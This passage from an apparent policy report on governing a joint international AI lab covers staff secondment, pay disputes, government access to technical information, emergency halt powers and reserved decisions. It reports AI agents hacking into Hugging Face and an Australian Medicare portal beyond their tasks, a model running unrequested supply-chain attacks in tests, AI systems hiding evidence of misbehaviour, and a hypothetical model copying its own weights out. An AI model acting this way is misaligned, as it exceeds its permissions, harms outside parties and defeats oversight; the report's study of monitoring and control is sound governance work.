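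The Dutch study shows what secondees do day to day. Its 90 respondents were 46 of the 62 Dutch experts then at the Commission and 44 former ones, and the researchers interviewed 28 of them at length. Just over half of the current experts used their contacts in the Netherlands weekly, and the same share sent written information home monthly. One said, "The Commission is my boss, but I will go back", and was careful when criticizing the Netherlands. Another said that early warnings from secondees let colleagues at home seek allies or prepare "sabotage strategies" against a proposal. The experts said that the Dutch government gave them no instructions. One claimed that Britain did instruct its secondees, though it is easy to say this about another country.

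The two studies are compatible, because an official can do honest work for the Commission and still tell her ministry what the Commission is planning. The first survey measured whose interests officials served in their work, but for an AI lab, the information they pass to their governments may matter more.

There is less evidence here about permanent officials. The Dutch secondees thought that permanent officials from the Netherlands were more independent and had far less contact with ministries at home. That fits Hammarskjöld's argument, but it is only the secondees' impression, and it doesn't show whether permanent officials favour their own countries in their decisions.

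### The pay dispute at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in Oxfordshire, employed colleagues on different terms for two decades. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and its member states set it up in 1978. Under JET's statutes, staff from the host, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, stayed on the Authority's payroll. Staff from the other members received temporary contracts with the European Commission, which paid much better, and their home laboratories promised to take them back. Everyone worked for the same director and had won their posts through the same competitions.

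British staff sued and lost in 1987. According to the Court of First Instance's *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004), the Court of Justice found that the host's special position justified the difference, and noted that the project would last only a limited time. But the governments kept extending the project, which they had planned to run for twelve years. By 1992, about 250 Britons were earning between £15,000 and £25,000 on average, working beside colleagues who earned £30,000 to £50,000 (Watts, *Scientists in pay dispute win support*, 1992). The Britons held one-day strikes that summer, and an independent panel recommended giving them Commission contracts.

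In 1996 the Court of First Instance ruled that the difference had become unlawful, citing the project's longer life, the host's smaller role and the disruption the dispute was causing. It awarded no damages because it didn't consider the breach serious enough. Two years later the governments chose the cheaper way to make the terms equal. New staff from every country would stay on their home employers' terms and receive an allowance, so none of them would get the contracts the British had asked for.

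Another group, JET's contractors, did receive compensation. JET had never filled all its posts with staff from its members, so it hired engineers, draughtsmen and technicians through private companies. In 1989 it filled 383 of the 470 funded posts in the project team. Contractors made up 37 percent of the workforce in 1986 and about half in 1998. They had one-year contracts, but eight of the thirteen who brought the *Eagle* case had stayed for more than ten years, and some contractors ran teams. In 2004 the court found that they had been doing the project team's work all along, that the Commission should have hired them as temporary staff, and that its failure to do so was "serious misconduct".

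In July 2007 the court ordered the Commission to pay almost £30 million to more than 100 people, an average of somewhat under £300,000 each, according to *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), an account by the claimants' barristers at Monckton Chambers. Another 110 former contractors claimed in 2009, but a tribunal held that they had waited too long. In *Allen and Others v Commission*, the General Court rejected their argument that no time limit applied.

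Relying on members to supply staff quickly is risky. At JET, almost one post in five was empty eleven years after the project began. JET's founders also had a defensible reason to treat the host's employees differently for twelve years, but nobody removed the difference when the project was extended to twenty-one. A lab's founding agreement could make any such difference in treatment expire on a fixed date, even if the council extends the project.

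### Company pay and knowledge that goes home

An AI lab would have a wider pay gap to manage than JET had, because it would be competing with companies for the same researchers. Suppose the example lab needs 300 people whom companies would pay $2 million a year, and national ministries pay similar specialists $200,000. (Both figures are invented.) Matching the companies for all 300 costs an extra

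300 × $1.8 million = $540 million a year,

or 2.7 percent of the lab's budget. The governments could afford this, though ministers might find it hard to defend salaries many times their own.

If 100 of the 300 are secondees on their home salaries, they earn a tenth of what their colleagues earn. At JET, a pay gap of about a factor of two was enough to cause strikes. The survey of Commission secondees also suggests that people who feel they are treated worse than permanent staff will identify less with the lab. The lab could top up their pay for $180 million of the $540 million, but each of them would then face a 90 percent pay cut on going home, and many would presumably join a company instead. Equal pay would make secondees less dependent on their ministries but also less likely to bring anything back, so the governments have to decide which they want more.

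Secondees could take home what they learn at the lab, including how to build the models. If each of the nine governments lends 20 people for two years at a time, 90 leave every year, or 450 in five years. The lab can search its networks for copied weights, but it can't remove what someone remembers about which data helped, which methods failed and how the staff rescued a training run that was going wrong. CERN hardly has this problem because its convention requires it to publish its results.

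Some governments will see this knowledge as part of what they paid for. But only members with many processors could use it to train large models of their own, perhaps for their armed forces. The usual rule of independence wouldn't prevent this. The UN Charter and the CERN convention forbid staff to take outside instructions while performing their duties, but those duties end when a secondee goes home. The lab would need a separate duty of secrecy that continues after secondees leave, and it might have to enforce that duty in the courts of the country that gained from a breach.

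Permanent staff can also resign and take the same knowledge to a company, so hiring only them wouldn't solve the problem. The lab could instead divide the work by how sensitive it is. Its own employees could keep the detailed methods for large training runs to themselves, while secondees worked on physical security, testing, and safety research that the lab means to share with its members. Testing needs more care, because that is where a government has most to gain from a favorable or unfavorable result. Secondees could run the tests in mixed teams, against pass marks set beforehand, and an employee of the lab could sign the verdict.

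Companies might also offer to lend engineers and keep paying them. The Commission has accepted such offers. Hoedeman (2008), who was campaigning for stricter rules, writes in *Conflicts of Interests in the EU* that 33 lobbyists, many of them from industry, were revealed that year to be working there as seconded national experts on the payroll of private firms. Such a loan would solve a joint lab's pay problem at no cost to the governments, but the engineer would eventually return to a competitor knowing how the lab trains its models.

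## What governments can know about the lab's technical work

The two governments that fear hacking can argue usefully about the example lab's training run only if they know about it, understand what it might produce and hear of it in time. A council can fail on any one of these conditions even if it meets the others. For example, a delegate with a doctorate in computer science can't interpret records she never receives, and a same-day report is of little use to a ministry where nobody understands it.

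### Facts that stay inside the lab

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, built several models in 2026 that it had not released by November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, their training ended at different times between July and October, and they were behind a sharp speed-up in the company's own research. A government that watched only Anthropic's products would have missed them. The public knows about them because Anthropic let METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, study its internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

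A joint lab's owners could have the same gap in their knowledge. They might not know about a model that the director's staff use internally if she left it out of the council's papers, which she could do without lying to them.

Sometimes the staff don't have the facts either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, describes how Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen how people use a model. The gap involved known chemical and biological weapons. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Its *Updates* list summarizes the resulting advice to protect monitoring tools as carefully as anything else that security depends on.

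### Facts that few people can interpret

Governments have set up their own testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. These bodies can measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says their work on capabilities and on biological misuse led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems, though the company has reasons to speak well of the bodies that test its models.

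In September 2026 the British institute reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Testers switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking and put the model into a simulated network. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

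A minister could easily misread a clean test result. If testers run a model 100 times and see no attack, the true attack rate could still be 3 percent, because at that rate about one in twenty such tests would show no attacks (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A lab whose staff start 10,000 similar tasks a day could then see 300 attacks a day.

Some tests also can't reliably measure the strongest models. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A council that asked for this figure might get the same answer, "at least 16 hours", for two quite different models.

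Experts then have to weigh messier evidence that they can read in several ways. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other labs' models, as Lorica notes. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. A delegate without technical training could easily report the 12-fold figure to her minister instead of METR's estimate.

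### Who the expert is when AI does the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. METR's account is compatible with the figure but sounds less dramatic. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, while Anthropic's researchers told it that they use the models mostly as assistants.

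The example lab's council might well receive a number like this from its director, and could check it fairly cheaply. If independent specialists rated a random sample of 400 pieces of work, they would find the share to within about 4 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.043.

They would also have to agree on what "leads" means, which is probably harder.

The director's expertise is the main reason for delegating to her, but if AI agents design the experiments, write the code and summarize the results, she may know only what she has read in the summaries. For each result that matters to a decision, the council could ask which member of staff can explain it and has checked it without relying on the same model.

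Outside investigators face the same difficulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. Three researchers, two of them from METR, later spent a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. AI systems therefore produced the behaviour, the records of it and part of the explanation. The people who signed the report could check only some of this themselves.

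### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

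OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), a report on the hearing, dates the breach to 18 June and says that OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. Documents tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, make it possible to split up the delay. (They date the breach to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.)

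| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | up to 54 | Monitoring of agents as they work |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | at least 29 | A deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office on 19 September | 9 | A named person to receive reports |

The total is 92 days, about as long as the example lab's council goes between meetings. A rule requiring a report within 48 hours of discovery would have cut that only to about 65 days. It could also discourage a lab from looking for breaches, since the lab has to report only those it finds. The governments would therefore need to require monitoring too, and pay for it. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search old records for other incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue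 agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a year of searching would cost roughly $180 million, or 0.9 percent of the example lab's budget.

Monitoring seems to help. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

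A report could reach one of the council's member governments without reaching the people there who can understand it, as happened in Australia. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They spent four more days confirming the flaw and rated its impact as low. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier that year, with people who could have understood the report, but nobody told the institute for nine days.

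### Four remedies

A council can try to close these gaps in several ways, and none of them closes all three.

| Remedy | Seeing the facts | Understanding them | Hearing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically qualified delegates | No | Partly | No |
| Independent advisers to the council | Only with a right to the records | Mostly | No |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Yes, within their access | Mostly | Partly |
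| Fixed reporting duties | Only what staff have noticed | No | Yes |

Appointing delegates with technical experience is the least expensive way for governments to understand the lab's work. A delegate who has trained models herself would ask why the lab chose these tests, and whether a result of "no attacks" comes from 100 runs or 10,000. But she relies on the papers that the director sends, perhaps two weeks before a vote, and she also has to defend her government's position.

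Advisers who work for the council have more time than a scientific committee that meets a few times a year. They could rerun the lab's tests and answer a minister's question the same afternoon. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, or 0.1% of the example lab's budget. The founding agreement should give them a right to raw results, because otherwise they will mostly comment on the director's summaries.

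Evaluators see the most when they work inside the lab, and AI companies have recently begun to try this arrangement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, offering what he called employee-like access. The two companies have since acted on their pledges at different speeds.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Six people have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, lawyers' advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Anthropic's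 other evaluators have much less access so far.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors, on tighter terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR will examine a single large training run. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that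 none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

This falls well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic has come closer, but how much outsiders learn from its evaluators will depend on the redactions. In METR's 11-week study, a separate project that began before the September pledge, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

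A joint lab's council owns the lab, so unlike the public it can appoint the evaluators, set their scope and receive their full reports. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The comparison would suit a joint lab better, since a bank doesn't choose its examiners. McCandlish's worry about speeding up others would remain, because nine ministries could leak what they read. To reduce that risk, each government could send one or two people with security clearance to read the full reports at the lab.

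Reporting duties deal with delay if the drafters specify what triggers a report, how soon it is due and who receives it. For the example lab, the trigger might be any sign that a model has entered an outside computer without permission, and the deadline might be 48 hours, even if staff still know little. Kwon drew a similar lesson, telling the Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The report should reach a duty officer in each of the nine governments at the same time, because a government that heard first might prefer to keep the news to itself. An Australian official, for example, planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting law, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

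### Experts from the same small profession

Some people doubt that any of these experts can be independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from a documentary film that more than 20,000 people work on building AI with general abilities and fewer than 200 specifically on making it safe. In a field this small, an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a future employer. Business ties can make this worse. Accenture, a consulting firm that will be paid to evaluate Anthropic's models, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

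The best reply is that evaluators from this small community have contradicted the companies in print. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

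That is good evidence that evaluators will report bad news. It is weaker evidence that they will catch mistakes the whole profession shares, such as trusting a test that doesn't measure what everyone thinks it does. The council could add people trained in other fields, such as statisticians, network defenders and inspectors of nuclear plants, who would need some months to learn the subject. It could also bar evaluators from joining the lab for a year or two after they finish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its rules for assessors. But only a few hundred people in the world are qualified, and many of the best would turn the job down if the ban were long.

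## Emergency powers of the director, and approval afterwards

Even a warning that reaches nine governments within 48 hours can come too late. Suppose one night, a month into the example lab's large training run, monitoring software detects the model trying to copy its own weights to an outside computer. CERN's rules normally require ten days' notice for an extraordinary session of its council. Someone has to act that night, and if the founding agreement gives nobody the power to do so, the director must either exceed her authority or wait.

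The model of delegation gives a rough idea of when governments should let the director act alone. We assumed that each day's delay adds 0.1 to the loss. If it adds 2 instead, the loss is 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 when a council decides after ten days, but still only 4 when the director decides. It would be 3 if a board of resident representatives met within a day. On these numbers, the director needs an emergency power only for decisions that can't wait a day and a half, and an emergency doesn't justify leaving the governments out once they can meet.

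A clause that grants emergency powers must specify who declares the emergency and by what test, what that person may then do and for how long, and who must approve those actions afterwards.

### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" if an event is extraordinary, its spread across borders endangers other states, and it could require a coordinated response.

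The director-general first consults the state where the outbreak arose. If the two don't agree within 48 hours, the procedure goes ahead anyway, so a government can't keep an outbreak quiet by withholding consent. A committee of outside experts, whom the director-general picks from a standing list, then gives its views. The director-general makes the final decision.

After declaring an emergency, the director-general issues temporary recommendations to governments, for example on isolating patients or screening travellers. These expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, for up to three months at a time. They can't continue past the second World Health Assembly (the yearly meeting of all member states) after the declaration. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the text of these rules. No government has to confirm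 the declaration. Since the assembly usually meets in May, the director-general could keep renewing recommendations for almost two years after declaring an emergency in June.

That is a lot of discretion for one person. Governments probably accept it because it is mostly a right to raise the alarm and give advice that they may ignore. A lab's director controls the machines, so her emergency orders would take effect whether or not any government agreed.

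Amendments to the rules have been in force since 19 September 2025, according to the WHO. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which the director-general declares by the same procedure. The disease must be communicable and call for rapid, coordinated action by whole governments. It must also be doing, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several states, overwhelming their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. Because high risk is enough, the director-general can act before the damage is visible. A lab's clause would need similar wording, since a test that required proof of harm would be met only after the model had got out.

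Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments, most of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The WHO's rules let individual states reject amendments, but a lab's founders should not allow this, because the director could end up with different emergency powers over different members.

### Mpox in July 2022

The WHO's emergency committee on mpox, then called monkeypox, met for the second time on 21 July 2022. Countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths since January, according to the WHO (2022). The agency still assessed the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe, as it had at the committee's first meeting four weeks earlier.

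The members who wanted a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the test, that cases were rising and that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. They expected a declaration to bring money, political attention and fairer access to vaccines. Their opponents replied that most of the cases were in 12 countries, that numbers were levelling off in some of them, and that the disease seemed mild. They also thought a declaration might do harm by increasing the stigma on gay men, especially where homosexuality is a crime, and by frightening the general public into demanding vaccines that should go to the people most at risk.

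Nine members of the World Health Organization's emergency committee opposed declaring monkeypox a global health emergency, and six supported it (Chronicle.lu, *Monkeypox outbreak constitutes global health emergency*, 2022). The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, confirmed the count when he declared the emergency two days later. He was the first head of the agency to do this without the committee's agreement, according to DW's *Monkeypox* (2022).

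The two camps were partly answering different questions. The legal test concerns how serious the outbreak is, not whether declaring an emergency would help, so a member could accept that mpox met the test and still think a declaration unwise. Whoever drafts a lab's emergency clause should decide whether the director must show only that a danger exists, or also that her measure is likely to reduce it. The second requirement would restrain her more, but she would also have more to prove during the emergency.

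The WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* records that Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023, 292 days after he declared it. We can't tell from this whether he or the committee was right, because cases in some countries had started to level off before the declaration. The committee was still useful after he overruled it, because the WHO published the arguments on both sides and governments could judge his decision against the objections of experts he had chosen himself. A lab could require its director to send any dissenting advice to all nine governments along with her emergency order.

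### Emergency money at the United Nations

Governments have controlled the UN Secretary-General's emergency spending more tightly, mainly by limiting the amount. Under the draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for 2025* (2024), he could commit up to $8 million in 2025 without asking anyone, provided he certified that the money was for keeping peace and security. To commit more, he first needed the agreement of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, a small body that examines the UN's spending for the Assembly. If a Security Council decision required more than $10 million, the matter had to go to the General Assembly, in a special session if necessary. On 30 December 2025, the Assembly adopted without a vote a new resolution on such expenses for 2026 (UN General Assembly's *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth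 Committee)*).

The Secretary-General decides for himself whether the test is met, and he reports to the Assembly only afterwards. For 2025 the report was due at the session that opened in September 2026, as much as 20 months after the money was committed. A report that late can't undo a contract, so the governments rely on the ceiling to limit their losses. The example lab's council could set a ceiling of $50 million, enough to hire investigators and replace broken equipment. But that would also pay for about ten days of the large training run, so the clause should specify what the money is for.

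### ExoMars, where the governments decided

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ESA was preparing to send a rover to Mars that September in ExoMars, a joint mission with Russia. Russia had built the landing platform and was to supply the rocket. The member states' council, rather than ESA's director general, decided to suspend the mission. It met in Paris on 16 and 17 March, unanimously concluded that the cooperation could not go ahead, and instructed the director general to suspend it.

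The governments took three weeks to decide, and they had that time because the launch was six months away. They were also deciding how to treat Russia, and a space agency's director has no more expertise on that than ministers do. With mpox, each week of waiting meant more infections, and the judgement was largely medical. A lab's emergency clause should therefore cover sudden technical dangers. If one member state is invaded, or another threatens to pass the lab's work to an ally, the director can secure the weights for a few days, but the governments should decide what happens next.

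Suspending the mission was also expensive. Earth and Mars are well placed for a launch only about every 26 months, and ESA had to replace the Russian parts. It now plans to launch the rover in 2028.

### When emergency powers last

An emergency power may last longer than the crisis that justified it. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined this in *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), using six case studies involving the UN Security Council, the European Union and the WHO. In some cases the organization kept its new powers as part of its normal authority, which he calls a ratchet. In others the powers provoked a backlash, and governments or courts reversed or contained them, which he calls a rollback.

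He found that emergency powers lasted when their defenders could justify them as proportionate to the danger, and shrank when critics could show that they weren't. This explained his cases better than the organizations' formal design or the distribution of power among their member states.

The WHO's power grew in this way. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised travellers to avoid several places, though its rules at the time gave it no clear authority to do so. Two years later, governments added emergency declarations to the rules.

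Six cases is a small sample, and it is hard to measure how persuasive an argument was without being influenced by who won. But if Kreuder-Sonnen is right, the governments shouldn't rely on an expiry date alone, because a director who has handled one crisis well will easily get her powers renewed. They could require her to submit the evidence for each use of the power within a week, so that critics can use it in their arguments. They could also require more votes for each successive renewal.

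### Powers to stop and powers to act

Approval afterwards protects the governments only as far as they can still undo what the director did. The large run uses 100,000 processors at $2 an hour, so a halt costs at most $4.8 million a day in idle machines. If the director wrongly halts the run and nobody overrules her for 90 days, the lab loses up to $432 million. If the council ends the halt on the tenth day, the lab loses up to $48 million, which is 89 percent less. But if she wrongly publishes the model's weights, a council vote condemning this on the tenth day prevents none of the harm, because other people already have copies.

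The director might have a good reason for an emergency release. For example, a rival's model may have found flaws in software that hospitals use, and she may want to give network defenders the lab's model so they can find and repair the flaws before anyone exploits them. The founding agreement could let her give named organizations access on the lab's computers for a few days, but require consent before she hands over the weights. The council could end the access early, though it couldn't take back what the defenders had learned.

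*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar distinction for a single AI project under the US government. The project's board would make reversible, lower-risk decisions by simple majority, but would need a larger majority for decisions that may be irreversible.

Prior consent can be quick. The US government has a system called CRITIC for sending urgent intelligence to its top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and officials now practise delivering them in under ten minutes. A lab could reach its nine duty officers just as fast. The officers would also need authority to vote, or the decision would be delayed while they tried to reach their ministers.

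Deleting a model's weights would stop it permanently, so an emergency power to halt should cover pausing a run and disconnecting machines, but not deletion. Switching off a model that hospitals already depend on may also hurt people within the hour.

### Letting any technician halt a run

The technical staff will usually notice a dangerous model before the director does. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any of them, however junior, halt a training run immediately. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault.

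A technician who wanted a halt would go to one designated person, whose only task would be to carry it out. Senior staff would take turns in this post, and while on duty they would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it. Within the hour, the technician would have to send written reasons to the internal compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to make a case that it was safe to continue. The president could also order a halt through the same designated person.

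The obvious objection is that someone who wanted the project to fail could keep stopping it in the name of safety. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a halt, which the two teams would have to review quickly. Whether that is fast enough depends on how suddenly a model could escape control. Some people think a system that improves itself could become far more capable than any human within hours or minutes. This is speculative, but Hastings-Woodhouse argues that nobody can rule it out. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the immediate halt because any pause longer than an hour would need senior approval.

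A member government might sabotage a joint lab's run by having its staff halt it repeatedly. If it had lent the lab 20 people and each halted the run for an hour, the run would lose most of a day. The lab could refuse a second halt on the same evidence, whoever asked for it. It should not punish honest mistakes, because staff who fear for their careers will hesitate when the danger is real.

A joint lab also has no president. If each of the nine governments could order an indefinite halt, each would have a veto over every run, which the founders may have avoided giving them elsewhere. Each government could instead have the same right as a technician to stop a run briefly and give its reasons.

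### What a wrong halt costs

A longer halt costs more, so it should require stronger evidence. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and a halt would certainly prevent it. The table shows the smallest chance of disaster that would justify a halt of each length, and one way the example lab could divide the authority. The $10 billion figure and the division of authority are invented.

| Length of halt | Who may order it | Cost at most | Chance of disaster that justifies it |
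|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Any technician | $200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 day | Head of the risk team | $4.8 million | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 days | Director | $48 million | 1 in 210 |
| 45 days | Council | $216 million | 1 in 46 |

These costs are upper limits because the processors can run smaller experiments in the meantime, but they don't include the effect of falling behind competitors, which could easily matter more.

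False alarms would be common but affordable. If 500 people may halt the run and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so wrongly on any day, somebody will wrongly halt it on 39 percent of days (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). Over 90 days there would be about 45 wrong halts of an hour each, costing $9 million, or 2 percent of the cost of the run. The larger danger may be that staff stop taking alarms seriously after so many false ones.

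The governments will disagree over the long halts. Suppose the director has stopped the run for ten days and the council then needs six votes out of nine to decide anything. If the halt lapses unless the council confirms it, four governments can restart the run by refusing to confirm. If the halt continues until the council lifts it, four governments can keep the run stopped. To keep it stopped, the example lab's two worried governments would need four allies under the first rule but only two under the second.

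Hastings-Woodhouse's plan follows the second rule, since training would resume only with the board's approval. A single American project could follow this rule more easily, because it would have no domestic competitors. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. The example lab has competitors too, so its bold governments will have a serious argument for restarting after a few weeks, even if the staff still can't explain what the model did that night.

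## Which decisions should need government approval

The founders of a joint lab have to decide who may start a training run and who makes the lab's other decisions, as well as who may stop a run in an emergency. Several published plans for government-owned AI projects list the decisions that governments would keep, and the lists differ a good deal.

### What the published plans reserve

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", with the United States and eight allies as founding members. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a "CERN for AI" under a board of political representatives. Hastings-Woodhouse writes about a project that belongs to the United States alone and gives its main approvals to a board of technical experts. The table compares what each plan reserves. (A scaling policy ties a lab's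 safeguards to its models' abilities, and a constitution is the set of written rules that staff train a model to follow.)

| Decision | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | US-only project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs development | Members choose the contractor | Political board appoints the executive director | Not specified |
| Safety rules | Members agree on a scaling policy | Political board approves a safety framework | Expert board sets limits on risk |
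| The project's own large training runs | Not listed | Political board, if "significant" | Expert board, at each new level of computing |
| Limits on the model's constitution | Members | Not listed | Not listed |
| Use of a model inside the project | Not listed separately | Not listed | Expert board, for specified research uses |
| Deployment outside the project | Members | Political board, if "significant" | Not specified |
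| Release of weights | Members | Political board, if "significant" | Not specified |
| Handing intellectual property to companies | Members | Not listed | Not specified |
| Membership | Members, to exclude a willing applicant or judge a non-member's standing | Political board sets the terms | Does not arise |
| Changes to the founding rules | Members | Political board and executive director approve a plan for them | Not specified |
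| Enforcement of the project's agreements | Members | Not listed | Not specified |
| Yearly budget | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

In the Intelsat for AGI, the members, rather than management, may still make decisions that are off the list. They decide listed matters by two thirds of the votes and everything else by a simple majority. The United States has 52 percent of the votes, so it could approve the project's training runs alone, subject to the scaling policy. Members would need permission to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. That threshold is about three times the size of the example lab's planned run, so any member could carry out a run like the lab's at home without permission.

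Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The plan's summary says that a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could pass a listed decision against all eight of its allies if countries that joined later supplied another 15 percent of the votes.

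Petropoulos and colleagues would put politicians on the board because they think a board that looked politically neutral would encourage governments to exert influence covertly. Their executive director could choose the rest of the leadership team and make all day-to-day decisions. Adding a layer of management is one of the few decisions that would need the board's permission. This rule is meant to protect the programme directors, who would otherwise lose their freedom to new managers above them.

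Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the expert board to technical safety and leave the strategic use of AI to the rest of the government, but concedes that the two can't be sharply separated. An expert who worries about a foreign rival may accept more risk without noticing.

None of the three lists includes the yearly budget, although the councils of CERN, ESA and ESO all vote on theirs. Petropoulos and colleagues may have left it out on purpose, because they fear that governments with influence over programme funding would favour their own industries. That is a good reason not to let governments vote on individual programmes, but a weak reason to deny them a vote on the total budget.

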